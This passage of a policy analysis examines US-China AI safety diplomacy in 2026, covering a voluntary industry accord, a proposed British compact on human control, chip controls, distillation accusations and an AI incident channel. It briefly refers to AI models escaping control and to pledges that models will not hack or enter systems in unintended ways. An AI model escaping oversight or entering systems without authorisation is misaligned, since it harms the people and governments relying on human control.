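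### A voluntary accord and a British proposal

Four days after Xi left Washington, Trump signed a two-page accord on AI safety with the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers: controls on each model during training and use, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. The companies also promised that their models would not hack or enter systems in unintended ways. The accord creates no legal duties, but Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves.

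The accord could help the incident channel indirectly, since a company that monitors its models properly is more likely to notice an escape. But the auditors report to the company's board, so Beijing has nothing to check and Washington depends on what the companies choose to pass on. Trump had said at the September summit that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. A voluntary accord suits that aim because he can relax or ignore it if China gets closer.

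On 30 November, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on all countries to agree that humans must keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, November 2026). Britain will chair the G20 in 2027 and hopes to use the position to secure a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks, beneficial use and the disclosure of risks and incidents. A wider agreement on disclosure would cover the incidents of 2026 better than a channel between Washington and Beijing, since one of them took place in Australia. Xi could readily agree to the statement on human control, since he said much the same in Shenzhen. Trump would be harder to persuade, at least to sign anything that looks like regulation, and a compact mild enough for him might ask for little more than the Bletchley Declaration did.

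### The competition continues

None of these meetings stopped the two countries from competing. The United States tightened its controls on AI chips two weeks before Bletchley and again about two weeks after the Lima statement. On the day of the Geneva talks, Biden announced steep new tariffs on Chinese electric cars and computer chips. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports more curbs on AI chips around the time of the Shenzhen summit.

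On 8 September 2026, less than two weeks before Bessent proposed the alert system, three American agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by distillation. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew. China called the charge groundless. An official who believes the other side's companies are stealing models will be slow to tell that side how a model escaped.

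Spending has not slowed either. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026) reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together plan to invest up to about $740 billion in 2026. Chinese companies are building too, though with far fewer advanced chips. Harjani expects the talks to have little effect on this, because companies on both sides will keep looking for an advantage.

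### Fear, trade and summit politics

Shared fear explains part of what the two countries have done. Trump and Xi bargained over tariffs and rare earths in October 2025 without discussing AI safety, so trade bargaining does not seem to produce AI talks by itself. They discussed it seven months later, after Mythos, and agreed on an incident channel two months after the attack on Hugging Face. The two countries have also discussed AI safety under both Biden and Trump, who see AI regulation very differently.

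Trade and summit politics better explain the timing of the AI dialogue and who took part. The main negotiators in September were a treasury secretary and an economic vice-premier who were also working on tariffs. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes their exchanges on AI as part of consultations on economic and trade issues. With three leaders' meetings in one year, the two governments regularly needed something to announce, and an AI dialogue requires smaller concessions than a tariff cut. The leaders discussed large tariff reductions in Shenzhen, but the talks ended with no tariff changes, according to China Briefing's *Shenzhen APEC 2026* (2026).

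Frightened governments would probably also have done more between the summits. When American and Soviet negotiators signed the hotline agreement in 1963, they had already settled the cable's route and the supply of the encoding machines. In 2026 the American and Chinese leaders announced a channel but left its staffing, the threshold for using it and its opening date for later. The two governments may be working on these details quietly, and ten weeks is not long, but a government that expected an AI crisis soon would have reason to settle them quickly.

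The fear that Washington and Beijing share may also be narrower than their language suggests. Trump calls the danger of an AI takeover a hoax. Beijing speaks of losing control but objects to measures that would stop China from catching up. Both have more obvious reason to fear cyberattacks and accidents that one side mistakes for an attack. Those fears are enough to justify an alert channel. A government that expected to lose control of superintelligence would also want limits on development, and neither has proposed any to the other in public.
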